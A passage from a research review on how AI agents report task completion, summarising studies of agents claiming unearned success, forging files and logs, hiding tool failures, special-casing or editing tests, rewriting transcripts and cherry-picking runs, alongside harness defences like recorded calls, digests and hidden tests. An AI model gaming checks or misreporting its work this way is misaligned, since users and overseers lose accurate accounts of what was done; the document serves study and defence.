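|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |

The clauses in a real task are rarely independent. Because one misunderstanding can break several at once, failures cluster in fewer tasks, and the agent completes more tasks in full than the formula predicts. If all 20 clauses always succeeded or failed together, "done" would be right 95% of the time. The case for separate rows is therefore strongest when a task combines unrelated demands, such as the invoice export's requirements for dates, permissions and speed.

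### The closest experiment to a direct test

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 100 short tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test run had crashed. A model received the user's request and the failed result, then wrote its reply. It couldn't retry anything, so replies could differ only in how they reported the failure.

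Each of six models answered every task twice under three sets of instructions. The first asked for an accurate and helpful reply. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and told the model to disclose the limitation. The third required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People then labelled all 3,600 replies.

| Share of replies | No special instruction | Request for transparency | Four required fields |
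|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a success that did not happen | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Contain invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful to the user | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The required fields had a more consistent effect across models than the request for transparency. With the request, the false success rate fell from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the required fields, the rate was 2% or lower for all six models.

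These reductions are large, but they may not carry over to ordinary completion reports, because most of the false successes came from prompts that put pressure on the model. In the first three models tested, the false-success rate without special instructions was 85% when the prompt forced a choice between answers, and those tasks alone account for about 60% of the false successes. The rate was also high when the prompt asked the model to conceal the failure, but it was close to zero for neutral requests, so the fields had almost nothing to improve there.

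Every task had failed, so a model that always reported failure would also have made no false claims of success. Zhu and colleagues included no tasks with working tools, so they could not test whether the fields make a model deny work it has completed. The wording, decision rules and layout changed together, so the evidence field may not be the part that helped. The labellers could often recognise the four-field format, and Zhu and colleagues do not report having a second person check the labels.

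The biggest difference from real agent work is that the failure was easy to see. An agent that leaves 46 of 221 files unopened gets no error message and has to work out for itself that it skipped them.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) used much longer tasks, in which the agent acts as a patient advocate. In one case, it must find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. To close a case, the agent must write a handoff that links each of its claims to evidence. Even so, 233 of 717 clear claims of completion (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

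The benchmark has no version without linked evidence, so the share might have been higher with free-form reports. But the agents never received the list of required outcomes, so an agent could attach sound evidence to every claim and still leave out an outcome it had not identified. A table that starts from the requirements would have a row for that outcome.

Asking agents for a general account of what they covered isn't enough either. OverclaimBench asked every agent how it had scoped its review, and most incomplete reviews still ended in a misleading report.

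### Tracking requirements during the work

If the agent updates the table as it works, it can act on an open row before it stops. The best test of this idea comes from web search. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions whose answers must satisfy at least three independent conditions. A separate model read each run and recorded whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent believed the condition was satisfied. An answer counted as underverified if the search results contradicted or failed to support at least one condition.

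In one illustration, an agent looks for a musician who meets four conditions and settles on Drake. The search results support one condition. The agent asserts another without evidence, overlooks a result that contradicts a third, and never checks the fourth. Agents also sometimes repeated similar searches, learned nothing new, and gave up. Ko and colleagues call the overall problem illusory completion, because the agent treats the question as settled when it isn't.

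The problem also affected TongyiDR, an agent trained for long research tasks that had the highest accuracy (56.7%) of the agents tested without help. It underverified 52.1% of its answers. In 19.1% of cases its answer was correct but underverified, so checking the final answer would not have revealed the missing work.

Ko and colleagues then added LiveLedger, a model that updates the list of supported, contradicted and open conditions after each search and gives the agent that list before its next step. They tested it with TongyiDR and with ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

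| Agent and change | Correct answers | Underverified answers |
|---|---|---|
| TongyiDR with LiveLedger | 56.7% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% |
| ReAct, smaller model, with LiveLedger | 36.3% → 41.4% | 62.8% → 57.7% |
| ReAct, larger model, with LiveLedger | 39.1% → 50.7% | 76.3% → 49.8% |
| ReAct, larger model, forced to keep searching | 39.1% → 41.3% | 76.3% → 52.9% |

The last row shows that much of the improvement in verification is possible without a list, but forcing the agent to continue took about 27 extra turns and hardly improved its answers. With the list, the agent needed fewer turns than before and was right more often, probably because it dropped unsuitable candidates sooner.

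Some of the improvement in the third row may come from how Ko and colleagues measured it. The same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, tracked the conditions during those runs and later judged whether they were verified, so the agent may have learned from the tracked list what the judge would accept. With a smaller model as the tracker, underverified answers fell by only 0.7 and 5.1 points. But at least part of the improvement is real, since human reviewers agreed with the judge in 93% of cases and GPT-5's separate grading also showed an improvement.

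The list was better at reminding agents of forgotten conditions than at stopping unsupported claims. With the larger model, the share of runs that ended with an unexamined condition fell from 60% to about 35%. With the smaller tracker, agents asserted more conditions without evidence than before. A completion report with the same pattern would have fewer missing rows but more rows falsely marked as met. Ko and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they measured what the agents had verified, not what the agents told the user.

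*TraceDev* provides similar evidence for programming. Its validator agent looks for requirements with no matching element in the design and design elements with no matching code. It sends these gaps back to the other agents for repair, up to three times. The researchers tested it on 125 use cases (structured descriptions of how people use a program) from a tourism system and an education system.

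With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the code for the tourism system passed 53.6% of the tests. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two other frameworks that divide software development among several agents, reached 23.4% and 18.7%. The three frameworks differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from traceability.

The researchers also removed one agent at a time, this time with DeepSeek-V3.2. Without the validator, the share of tested behaviour that a judge model could find in the code fell from 54.8% to 39.9%. Without the agent that writes and runs tests, the share of tests the code passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%. Tracing requirements seems to help the system include more of the required behaviour, while running tests greatly affects whether the code works. But removing the validator also removed its rounds of repair, so part of the validator's benefit may come from the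 extra revision.

Even the full system failed more than half of the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. Its record of links covers requirements, design and code, but not tests, so the links can be complete even when much of the code is broken. As with Ko and colleagues, the experiment measures the agents' work but not whether they described it accurately.

### Does the agent act on what it writes down?

An agent can record a problem correctly and still do nothing about it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents recognised that a search source was returning useless results but went on querying it. Showing them a running count of the useless results didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told the agents about their step limit and doubled it, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and were no more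 successful.

When the same agents had a second search tool, two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result in cases where the original source failed throughout. The models were small, and stopping a search differs from completing a requirement. Still, an agent may be more likely to act on "R5 not checked" if the row names the next step, a timed export of 50,000 rows.

Another weakness is that the agent may plan the right checks and then ignore the results. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) had Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, plan how to take on a new vendor. Before starting, the model reviewed its plan with a checklist that required it to list each obligation once, name evidence that somebody could check independently, and mark the plan as ready only if all the work was verifiable. The model produced a correct plan with six obligations every time.

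During the work, a claim about the data-processing agreement arrived without the required evidence. The workflow closed the task in all three runs when the model's claims were enough to close it. A program that first compared the evidence with each obligation kept the task open in all three runs. In a second version of the test, the program requested the missing evidence, received it and then closed the task.

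Because Salas designed the scenario to lack this evidence and all three runs repeat the same case, the result can't show how often agents close tasks too early. The checklist also came before the work, and nobody asked the model to complete a row for the agreement afterwards. But the experiment shows that naming the evidence in advance achieves little if nothing later checks whether it arrived.

An outside check can also prevent an agent from stopping too soon. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the agent still approved its own results after the researchers changed its prompt, so they gave the final decision to a program outside it. In one run, the program rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try further combinations. The agent ended up with the same baseline answer, but the extra search made it better supported. The paper describes individual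 runs, not a controlled comparison.

Strict outside checks can also block finished work. In another of Salas's tests, a program that judged whether sets of policy documents were complete rejected all 23 incomplete sets and also all seven complete ones. A completion report that followed such a check would never falsely claim success, but it would report every finished task as unfinished.

### Making false statements easier to find

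Specific claims help only if somebody can check them easily. If one row in a table of 20 is false and a reader checks five rows at random, the reader has a 25% chance of finding it. A program can check every row, but only for faults it can detect.

*Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) tested such a program on code. In one group of runs, the model had to attach a requirement number to every non-trivial line, and the program then searched for numbers that did not exist in the specification. The other groups used the same specification without citations in the code, or one of two existing specification tools. The experiment covered 20 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with GLM-5-turbo, and each task was run three times per condition.

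To measure detection, Panda planted unrequested functions, imports and other additions in the code, all of which passed the functional tests. With citations, the program detected 86.4% of the additions in the Claude experiment and 88.0% in the GLM experiment, and it raised no false alarms on correct code. It detected none of the additions in the other groups.

This contrast is less impressive than it looks because the planted lines were supposed to cite invented numbers such as REQ-099.1.1. The program was therefore searching for a marker the experimenter had put there, and in the other groups it had no citations to search. It missed additions that carried no citation, and in one of the larger Claude tasks it found only 20% of the planted additions. Panda suggests also checking for uncited lines, which would catch the additions it missed. But a model that adds an unnecessary function could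 just as easily cite a real requirement, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

Citations had no effect on whether the code worked, since every group passed all the functional tests. They did make the code less consistent. The similarity between Claude's separate attempts at the same task fell from 0.745 without citations to 0.535 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. Panda attributes this to the model placing the citations differently each time. But the comparison removed comments, including the citations, so placement alone can't explain the difference. Having to cite a requirement seems to have changed the code itself.

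In completion reports, agents probably cite the wrong requirement number less often than they overstate what real evidence shows. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents report what their actions establish, not just which commands they ran. They argue that placing the linter's output next to "All clean" would have exposed the mistake. For long tasks, they also recommend that agents keep completed outcomes and their evidence separate from pending checks. Yang and colleagues drew these recommendations from real failures but didn't test whether following them makes later reports more accurate.

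The wording of the evidence can also affect what the agent claims. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared 960 answers that agents gave from tool results worded either misleadingly or clearly. An agent overclaims if, for example, a search returns 20 documents and it reports that the whole archive contains 20. With misleading wording, agents overclaimed in 62–100% of answers, depending on the type of error. With clear wording, the rate fell to 8% for overclaims about scope, 0% for completeness, and 20% for uncertainty.

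Errors about the source of an identifier still occurred in 94% of answers. A table row is hard to check if the agent credits a result to the wrong source. A harness could reduce such errors by filling in commit hashes and tool-call numbers itself. It could also report its results more precisely, such as "175 of 221 files opened" when the agent finishes a review.

### Training agents to give an account of each instruction

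A format can't do much if training has taught the model that admitting failure lowers its reward. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers tried to remove that penalty. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession that states whether it complied with each of its instructions. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task.

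An agent that has met 19 of 20 clauses therefore loses nothing by admitting the missing one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the results as low false-negative rates, meaning the trained models seldom failed to confess to misbehaviour.

Of the training methods, confession training is the closest to a requirement-to-evidence table, since the model has to account for every instruction. But a confession states whether the model complied and may not say where the evidence is. A low rate of missed misbehaviour also doesn't show how often a model confesses to faults it didn't commit, or whether going through the instructions one by one adds anything to the separate reward. A model can also confess only to faults it has noticed, so if the agent wrongly thinks it opened all 221 files, an honest confession will repeat the mistake.

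The confession helps users only if they see it. The model can still write "done" in its main answer while listing two instructions it didn't follow in the confession. The rule that the opening sentence must agree with the overall status would prevent this only if the harness applies it to the answer the user reads.

Honest reporting may extend beyond the tasks used in training. In research on Self-Report Fine-Tuning, models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. This is encouraging, but admitting to an objective is different from remembering which of several hundred files remain unread.

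Both methods train the same weights the model uses for its normal work, so they could in theory make it worse at the task. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training an honest persona in a small set of additional weights, which are inactive while the main model works. Any improvement in honesty would therefore affect only the report, and the agent would leave as many clauses unmet as before.

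OpenAI's earlier training on impossible tasks didn't stop the GPT-5.6 models from giving misleading reports on OverclaimBench, where they had to admit a partial gap rather than a complete failure. The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that this difference doesn't fully explain the misleading reports. Their tasks resemble impossible ones because the model couldn't complete them, yet GPT-5.6 Terra falsely claimed success in 25.0% of its replies without special instructions. The request for transparency reduced this to 5.5%, and the required fields reduced it to 2.0%. The model could evidently report these failures, but under pressure it often didn't unless the instructions called for it.

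Training could resemble the table more closely if it used tasks in which the agent can meet only some of the clauses, and if it scored each row. Suppose a correct "met" earns one point, "not checked" earns nothing, and a false "met" loses nine points. The agent then gains from writing "met" only if it is more than 90% sure that the clause holds. Without the penalty, "met" would never score lower than "not checked", however little the agent had checked. The agent would still have to receive less reward for the work when it honestly writes "not checked" than when it has actually met the clause, or it could learn to skip difficult clauses.

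Such a reward requires a grader that can determine whether each clause holds. If the grader has only the evidence the agent supplies, training may reward convincing evidence whether or not it is true.

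## How can an agent fabricate the evidence it supplies?

An agent can quote output that no command produced, create a file that looks like a result, or weaken a check until it passes. A harness that records every command exposes invented output. Fake files and weakened checks are harder to catch because the recorded commands really ran, so someone has to read the record closely. Digests can reveal later changes to stored evidence, but they can't show that the evidence was true when it was stored.

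Suppose the agent in the invoice example marks R5, the 10-second limit for 50,000 rows, as met after timing only 1,200. It could do so in any of these ways:

- Invented output: it writes "50,000 rows in 6.2 seconds" in the evidence column, although no export of that size ran.
- Invented file: it creates `benchmark.txt`, types the same figure into it and cites the file.
- Emptied check: it lowers the row count inside `test_export_50000_rows` to 1,200 and cites the passing test.

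The three rows look equally convincing. A reader who follows the locator finds no run behind the invented output, but finds a real file or a real passing test behind the other two. As with overclaims, "fabrication" here describes what the agent produced, whether or not it meant to deceive.

Citing a real figure for the wrong run is different from inventing one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, calls this misattribution and notes that earlier studies did not separate it from fabrication. One of them, MLR-Bench, reported "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. That percentage doesn't show how many of the numbers were invented.

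### Output that no command produced

Transluce, an AI research organisation, gave an early account of this problem in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool to run it. When users challenged the claim, the model defended it by making up more details, such as that it had run the code on a laptop.

Agents with tools also invent results. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. They label an incident "deception" if the agent claimed to have taken an action without evidence that it had, and "fabrication" if it also forged supporting evidence, such as a test log. They counted 86 cases of deception (15.7%) and 53 of fabrication (9.7%).

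In one incident, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. It then claimed to have undone the change and said that `git diff`, which lists modifications, showed none, although the modifications were still there. The user could disprove this with a single command. In another incident, an agent invented a history of Git commits to explain why its code had crashed.

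These percentages are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents forge evidence, and they exclude any forged log that nobody noticed. The count also depends on how incidents are classified. When Al Hasan and Biswas separately classified what the agents had done in each incident, they recorded 60 fabrications in bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in their main classification. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines real coding sessions for false impressions of success and describes them as rare, but not negligible given how much code agents now write.

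An agent may also have a real result and report the opposite. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was validated and that all its citations resolved, although a judge had told it one round earlier that there were no matching citations.

### Files that stand in for a result

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents do when a tool breaks or a file is missing. The name comes from research on organisations, where subordinates sometimes hide failures from their superiors. The paper defines upward deception as

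Φ(R_f, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R_f the final report and τ the execution record. The function Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds only when the report makes the task look successful and the record shows that it failed.

The benchmark has 200 tasks of five types, set in fields such as medicine, economics and law. Each is a simple request, such as answering a question from an attached file, but contains an obstacle. Guo and colleagues removed explicit pressure to succeed and warnings against fabrication from the prompts. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

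| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file-reading tool | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1), 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File lacks the information | Answered without reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1), 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Used the similar file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1), 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
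| No download tool | Hid the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 97.5% (two models) |
| No download tool | Fabricated the file | 22.3% | 5.0% (two models), 42.5% (Kimi K2) |
| Document does not exist online | Hid the failed download | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5), 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
| Document does not exist online | Fabricated the file | 45.0% | 0% (GPT-5), 70.0% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

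In the worst cases, agents wrote a medical record or policy report themselves, saved it under the requested name, and then analysed it as if they had downloaded it. The agents often had a clear sign that something was wrong. For example, one log contained the line "Dose found: None" shortly before the agent gave a specific dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner.

A requirement-to-evidence table would not necessarily reveal that an agent wrote a file itself instead of downloading it. The row "report downloaded" can give a correct path to a document that opens and covers the right subject. The execution record does reveal the substitution, because it shows a command writing the file's text rather than a download.

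GPT-5 also often wrote stand-in files, but it consistently labelled them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues count as honest. When the download tool was missing, however, it hid the failure in 72.5% of tasks.

The rates cover models from 2025 or earlier on tasks that none of them could complete as asked, so they are shares of failures, not of all work. GPT-5 was the only judge and also one of the models tested. Even if it made many mistakes as a judge, the rates are too high for concealment to be limited to one or two models.

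Guo and colleagues then looked for causes in three models with high rates of hidden failures: DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Many of the reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list. Without that requirement, the rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM. Agents are evidently more likely to hide a failure when the format has no place to report it, which is a good reason to keep "blocked" and "not checked" in the evidence table.

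In the download tasks, removing the follow-up work made the agents admit more failures, but they fabricated files as often or slightly more often. Removing hints about the file's contents made little difference. Telling the agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything unusual, reduced hidden failures in the reading tasks from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM.

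For the conference version of their paper, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a tool that agents could use to report failure. Hidden failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 90.0% to 67.5% when the agent had to notice that the file didn't contain the answer. When the requested document didn't exist, the share of tasks that ended with a fake file fell from 62.5% to 27.5%.

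### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Agents can also supply a genuine test result that is worthless as evidence. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench, so that the tests contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require a prime-number function to reject 7. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input.

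The main prompts instructed agents to follow the written task, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. No program that follows the written task can pass the tests, so every pass counts as cheating and nobody has to judge the agent's motives. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

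Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

- editing the tests
- special-casing, for example adding a line that returns "not prime" when the input is 7
- redefining comparison, so that a value counts as equal to whatever the test expects
- counting calls, so that the same input gives a different result the second time

The agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so cheating wasn't just a last resort on hard problems.

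Results for newer models vary widely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. Ghosh found 55 cheats across the whole study, all special cases in the code. In 16 of these, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The setup differs from that of Zhong and colleagues, so the results don't show a trend since GPT-5.

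Successive models from one company can also differ widely. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of unearned passes, reports violations in 68% of the passes it compared for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro and in none for GPT-6 Astra. The rates were 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. The audit concerns unearned passes in general, so these aren't rates of test tampering.

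An agent can also learn to cheat from legitimate work. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents repair outdated tests and keep notes for later sessions. The notes often contained a rule such as updating the test whenever it disagrees with the code. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with its own notes, up from 29% without them, while Fable 5 was barely affected.

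In a separate set of 50 cases, the tests were correct but the code had a broken safeguard. Agents with such notes sometimes rewrote the test so that it no longer caught the fault. In one case, this let a permission check give administrator rights to an unknown role. An evidence table for that work could cite the passing test as proof that the permissions were sound.

The exact rates on the SWE-bench tasks should be treated with some caution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken (for example, they failed to compile). A broken file gives an agent a legitimate reason to edit the tests. The comparison with and without notes is less affected by this problem because both conditions used the same tasks.

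Agents may be willing to disclose such shortcuts if asked. At the end of each run, Ghosh asked the agent to report what it had changed, why, and what the user should know. In all 55 reports on cheated tasks, the agents named the special case. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 special cases, mostly because they had written no visible text.

This reporting is much better than that on OverclaimBench, though the agents had already passed and each shortcut was usually a few lines they had just written. Still, asking how an agent got a test to pass could reveal more than asking whether it passed.

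### Recording by the harness

Four technical defences make fabrication harder, and each works against different kinds.

| Defence | Invented output | Invented file | Emptied check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness records each call | Exposed when somebody looks up the call | Visible as a file the agent wrote | Test edits are visible, special cases look like ordinary code |
| Digest of the recorded call | Exposed if the harness computes the digest | File stays unchanged, true or not | Result stays unchanged, meaningful or not |
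| Rerun in a clean environment | Exposed if the check is repeatable | Exposed if the verifier obtains the original | Passes again |
| Tests out of the agent's reach | No effect | No effect | Prevents edits, and hidden tests expose most special cases |

The harness can store each command, its output and its exit code (the number a program returns when it stops, where zero means success) before the model sees the results. If the harness also copies those results into the evidence column, the agent can't cite a run that never happened.

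A zero exit code shows only that the last program reported success. The command `echo "214 tests passed"` prints that text and returns zero without running any tests. Adding `|| true` to a test command makes it return zero even when the tests fail. The reader therefore needs the full command as well as the result.

The agent must also be unable to edit the record. Ghosh demonstrated the risk with a script that rewrote an agent-side transcript. The rewrite hid two calls from a simple checker that read the transcript, but a signed copy outside the agent's sandbox still contained them. The demonstration shows that such tampering is possible, but Sonnet 5.5 never edited its transcript in 40 trial runs.

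Records can also have gaps. METR (2026) investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and notes that its datasets missed a small fraction of the activity. Even a complete record needs interpretation. Ghosh's fixed rules, applied to the record alone, caught 27 of the 55 cheats but missed special cases that resembled ordinary code, such as returning zero when an input is zero. A record can also make an honest agent look dishonest. In a pilot with a small model, a label based only on actions marked nine runs as false claims of completion, but in all nine the agent had admitted editing the contradictory test.

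*EPISTEME* (2026) adds the agent's stated purpose for each tool call to the record, and a program checks whether the call's effects contradict that purpose. This check can expose a mismatch, but an agent can still give a plausible reason for a harmful edit.

Telling an agent that its session is recorded may also discourage cheating. On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times with the ordinary prompt and 6 times after Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." A direct instruction not to special-case tests reduced the count to one. Neither change reduced honest passes on the original tasks.

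### What a digest proves

Digests come from a cryptographic hash function, H. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different pieces of data with the same digest. For tool call number i, the harness can compute

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ command ‖ exit code ‖ output ‖ commit)

where ‖ means that the items are joined together. The row for R2 can then cite d₅₉, the digest of the call that counted 130 exported rows. To check it, a verifier recomputes the digest from the stored record. If the two differ, somebody has changed the record or the digest.

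Because each digest includes the previous one, deleting or reordering an earlier call changes every digest after it. Removing calls from the end doesn't change the remaining digests, so detecting it requires a copy of the latest digest stored elsewhere. An agent that can write to both the record and the digests can also alter a call and recompute the digests from that point on. A signature prevents this if the agent can't access the signing key. Ghosh kept the keys on the host machine, but acknowledges that outsiders can't verify this.

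Hashing evidence doesn't make it true, because a hash function processes false statements the same way as true ones. If the agent types "50,000 rows in 6.2 seconds" into `benchmark.txt` without ever running the export, the file still has a valid digest. A matching digest a year later proves only that the file still contains what the agent typed.

If the digest instead covers the harness's own record of a timed export, a match is much stronger evidence, because the harness ran the command and observed the result. The digest only preserves that observation, and the agent can still describe it wrongly. An agent could cite the correct digest of the 1,200-row export beside a claim about 50,000 rows, and a verifier that only recomputed digests would accept the claim.

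### Reruns and protected tests

A verifier can test the agent's claim again by installing the delivered commit in a fresh container, an isolated environment with none of the agent's leftover files, and repeating the planned checks. This exposes invented test results and results that depended on a package installed only on the agent's machine. For a downloaded document, the verifier can fetch it again from the original source and compare the digests of the two copies. A match is good evidence that the file is authentic, since the second copy didn't come from the agent.

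Some checks don't repeat safely or consistently. Repeating an email check would send the customer a duplicate, and the export time for R5 depends on the machine. A rerun also can't show which earlier results the agent left out of its report.

A clean rerun doesn't detect a check the agent has emptied if the verifier uses the agent's version of the tests. Ghosh's study counted a run as a pass only if the final files passed the visible tests in a fresh container, so all 55 special-cased solutions had passed a clean rerun.

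The tests have to come from a copy that the agent couldn't change. Zhong and colleagues compared two ways of restricting access on SWE-bench. Making the tests read-only helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing them, but agents could still special-case the tests or redefine comparisons. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

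A compromise is to give the agent some tests and withhold others. Ghosh ran the original, correct tests on a copy of the files taken after the agent's container had stopped. These hidden tests flag every cheat because the benchmark includes a correct version of each altered test. An ordinary project has no such set, so somebody would have to write independent tests for the most important clauses. For R5, the user could keep a test that times an export of 50,000 rows outside the repository.

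Locking every test would also block legitimate work. The invoice export must use ISO dates, so an old test that expects another format has to change. The agent can propose the change and list it separately in its report, but the user should approve it before the new test counts as evidence.

Agents also cheat less when they have another way to finish. Zhong and colleagues let them end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a person. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A status such as "blocked" can probably have the same effect only if the harness lets the agent finish with that row still open. If the harness keeps sending the agent back until every row is marked as met, the agent has the same incentive to cheat as before.

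## How can genuine evidence mislead through selection?

An agent can mislead a reader without inventing anything, by choosing which clauses to list, which runs to cite and which results to mention. Recording and signing the evidence don't prevent this, because the records it selects are all real. The best defence is to agree the list of clauses and runs before the work starts, so that readers can see when an item is missing. They still can't use the list to detect runs that took place outside it.

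### Selection in the clause list

The honest table for the invoice export ended as "incomplete", because the archive page had no button and nobody had timed a large export. If the agent writes its own clauses after finishing, the same work can produce a complete table:

| What the user asked for | What the agent lists | What no longer needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1. A button on both pages | There is an export button | The archive page |
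| R2. All filtered rows, and R3. ISO dates | The export works | Rows beyond the first page, and the date format |
| R4. No export without permission | No export without permission | Nothing |
| R5. 50,000 rows in under 10 seconds | No row | The large export |
| R6. API responses unchanged | API responses unchanged | Nothing |

The agent has weakened requirement R1, merged R2 with R3, and dropped R5. All four remaining rows are true and have sound evidence, so a reader who checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. The reader can find the gaps only by comparing the list with the original request.

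The agent that did the work therefore shouldn't write the list of clauses, at least not after it has information about which ones went badly. The user knows best what the task was for, but may not want to write out every clause. A model that hasn't been shown the work can write them instead, as in Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier scheme.

An independent list can go wrong when the verifier reads the task too literally. One task named three Python packages that a video program could use, and the verifier rejected a correct program because it also imported `sys`, a module that comes with Python. Such readings made the verifier miss the only correct solution in two of the 36 tasks where it had to choose between good and bad attempts.

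An independent author can also leave out the hard part. Another task asked for the document that was fifth most similar to a query, and the agent delivered the wrong one. With GPT-5.6-terra as the verifier's model, the conditions required only that the agent's record put a certain line in fifth place and that the file contained that line. Both were true, but no condition required the ranking to be right. The verdict was "partial" because one other record was unavailable. Sun and colleagues count this as a success, since the weaker GPT-5.6-luna had verified the wrong answer. But under their rules, the same conditions would probably have passed if the other record had been available.

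One of those conditions includes a similarity score from the agent's record, which a model given only the task couldn't have had. The model that wrote the conditions may have seen more than the task, because in these experiments only an instruction in the prompt barred it from using other tools. It would be safer for anyone copying the idea to block that model's access to the finished work.

It makes sense to have a separate model draft the clauses and the user correct them before work starts. The user still has to read the draft, which takes a minute if it has six rows, but they may skim it if it has forty.

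Even with a fixed list of requirements, the agent chooses what to test under each one. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages. In 45% of the stages where an agent's own tests targeted every criterion, the software still failed hidden tests of the requested behaviour. Poor choice of tests is only part of the reason, since 62% of those failures followed an earlier failed stage that the agent hadn't noticed. Agents also usually dismissed the result when their final self-test failed.

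### Selection among runs

Imagine that the speed of the large export depends on how busy the server is, and that it meets the 10-second limit only 30% of the time. If p is the chance that one run passes and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 0.3 and n = 5 gives 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

After five tries, the agent can probably cite a real 50,000-row export that took 9.4 seconds on the delivered commit. The run has the right object, version and scope, and its locator leads to an actual record. But the reader can't tell from that record that the other four runs were too slow.

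The loss of information can be large. Say the reader thinks it equally likely that the export always passes and that it passes 30% of the time:

| What the reader learns | Chance that the export always passes |
|---|---|
| The agent planned one run, and it passed | 77% |
| At least one of five runs passed | 55% |
| One run passed and four failed | 0% |

A reader who sees only the passing run will assume the first row applies, when the second or third does. The report can prevent this by stating the number of attempts, which the harness can count more reliably than the agent. The count requires a definition of an attempt, though. If the agent speeds up a slow query and tries again, the earlier failures belong to older code and needn't count against the new version.

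Choosing the best of several versions is also a form of selection. Wang and colleagues asked coding agents to improve an existing agent over several rounds, then delivered the version that scored highest on the visible examples. Over 25 runs, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on those examples but only 1.8 on unseen cases. In 19 runs, the chosen version led the runner-up by at most one solved example, so luck often decided the choice. In 14 runs, the agents had also tailored their work to the visible examples, which explains part of the gap.

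Agents don't always disclose such choices. *Beyond fabrication* summarises a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

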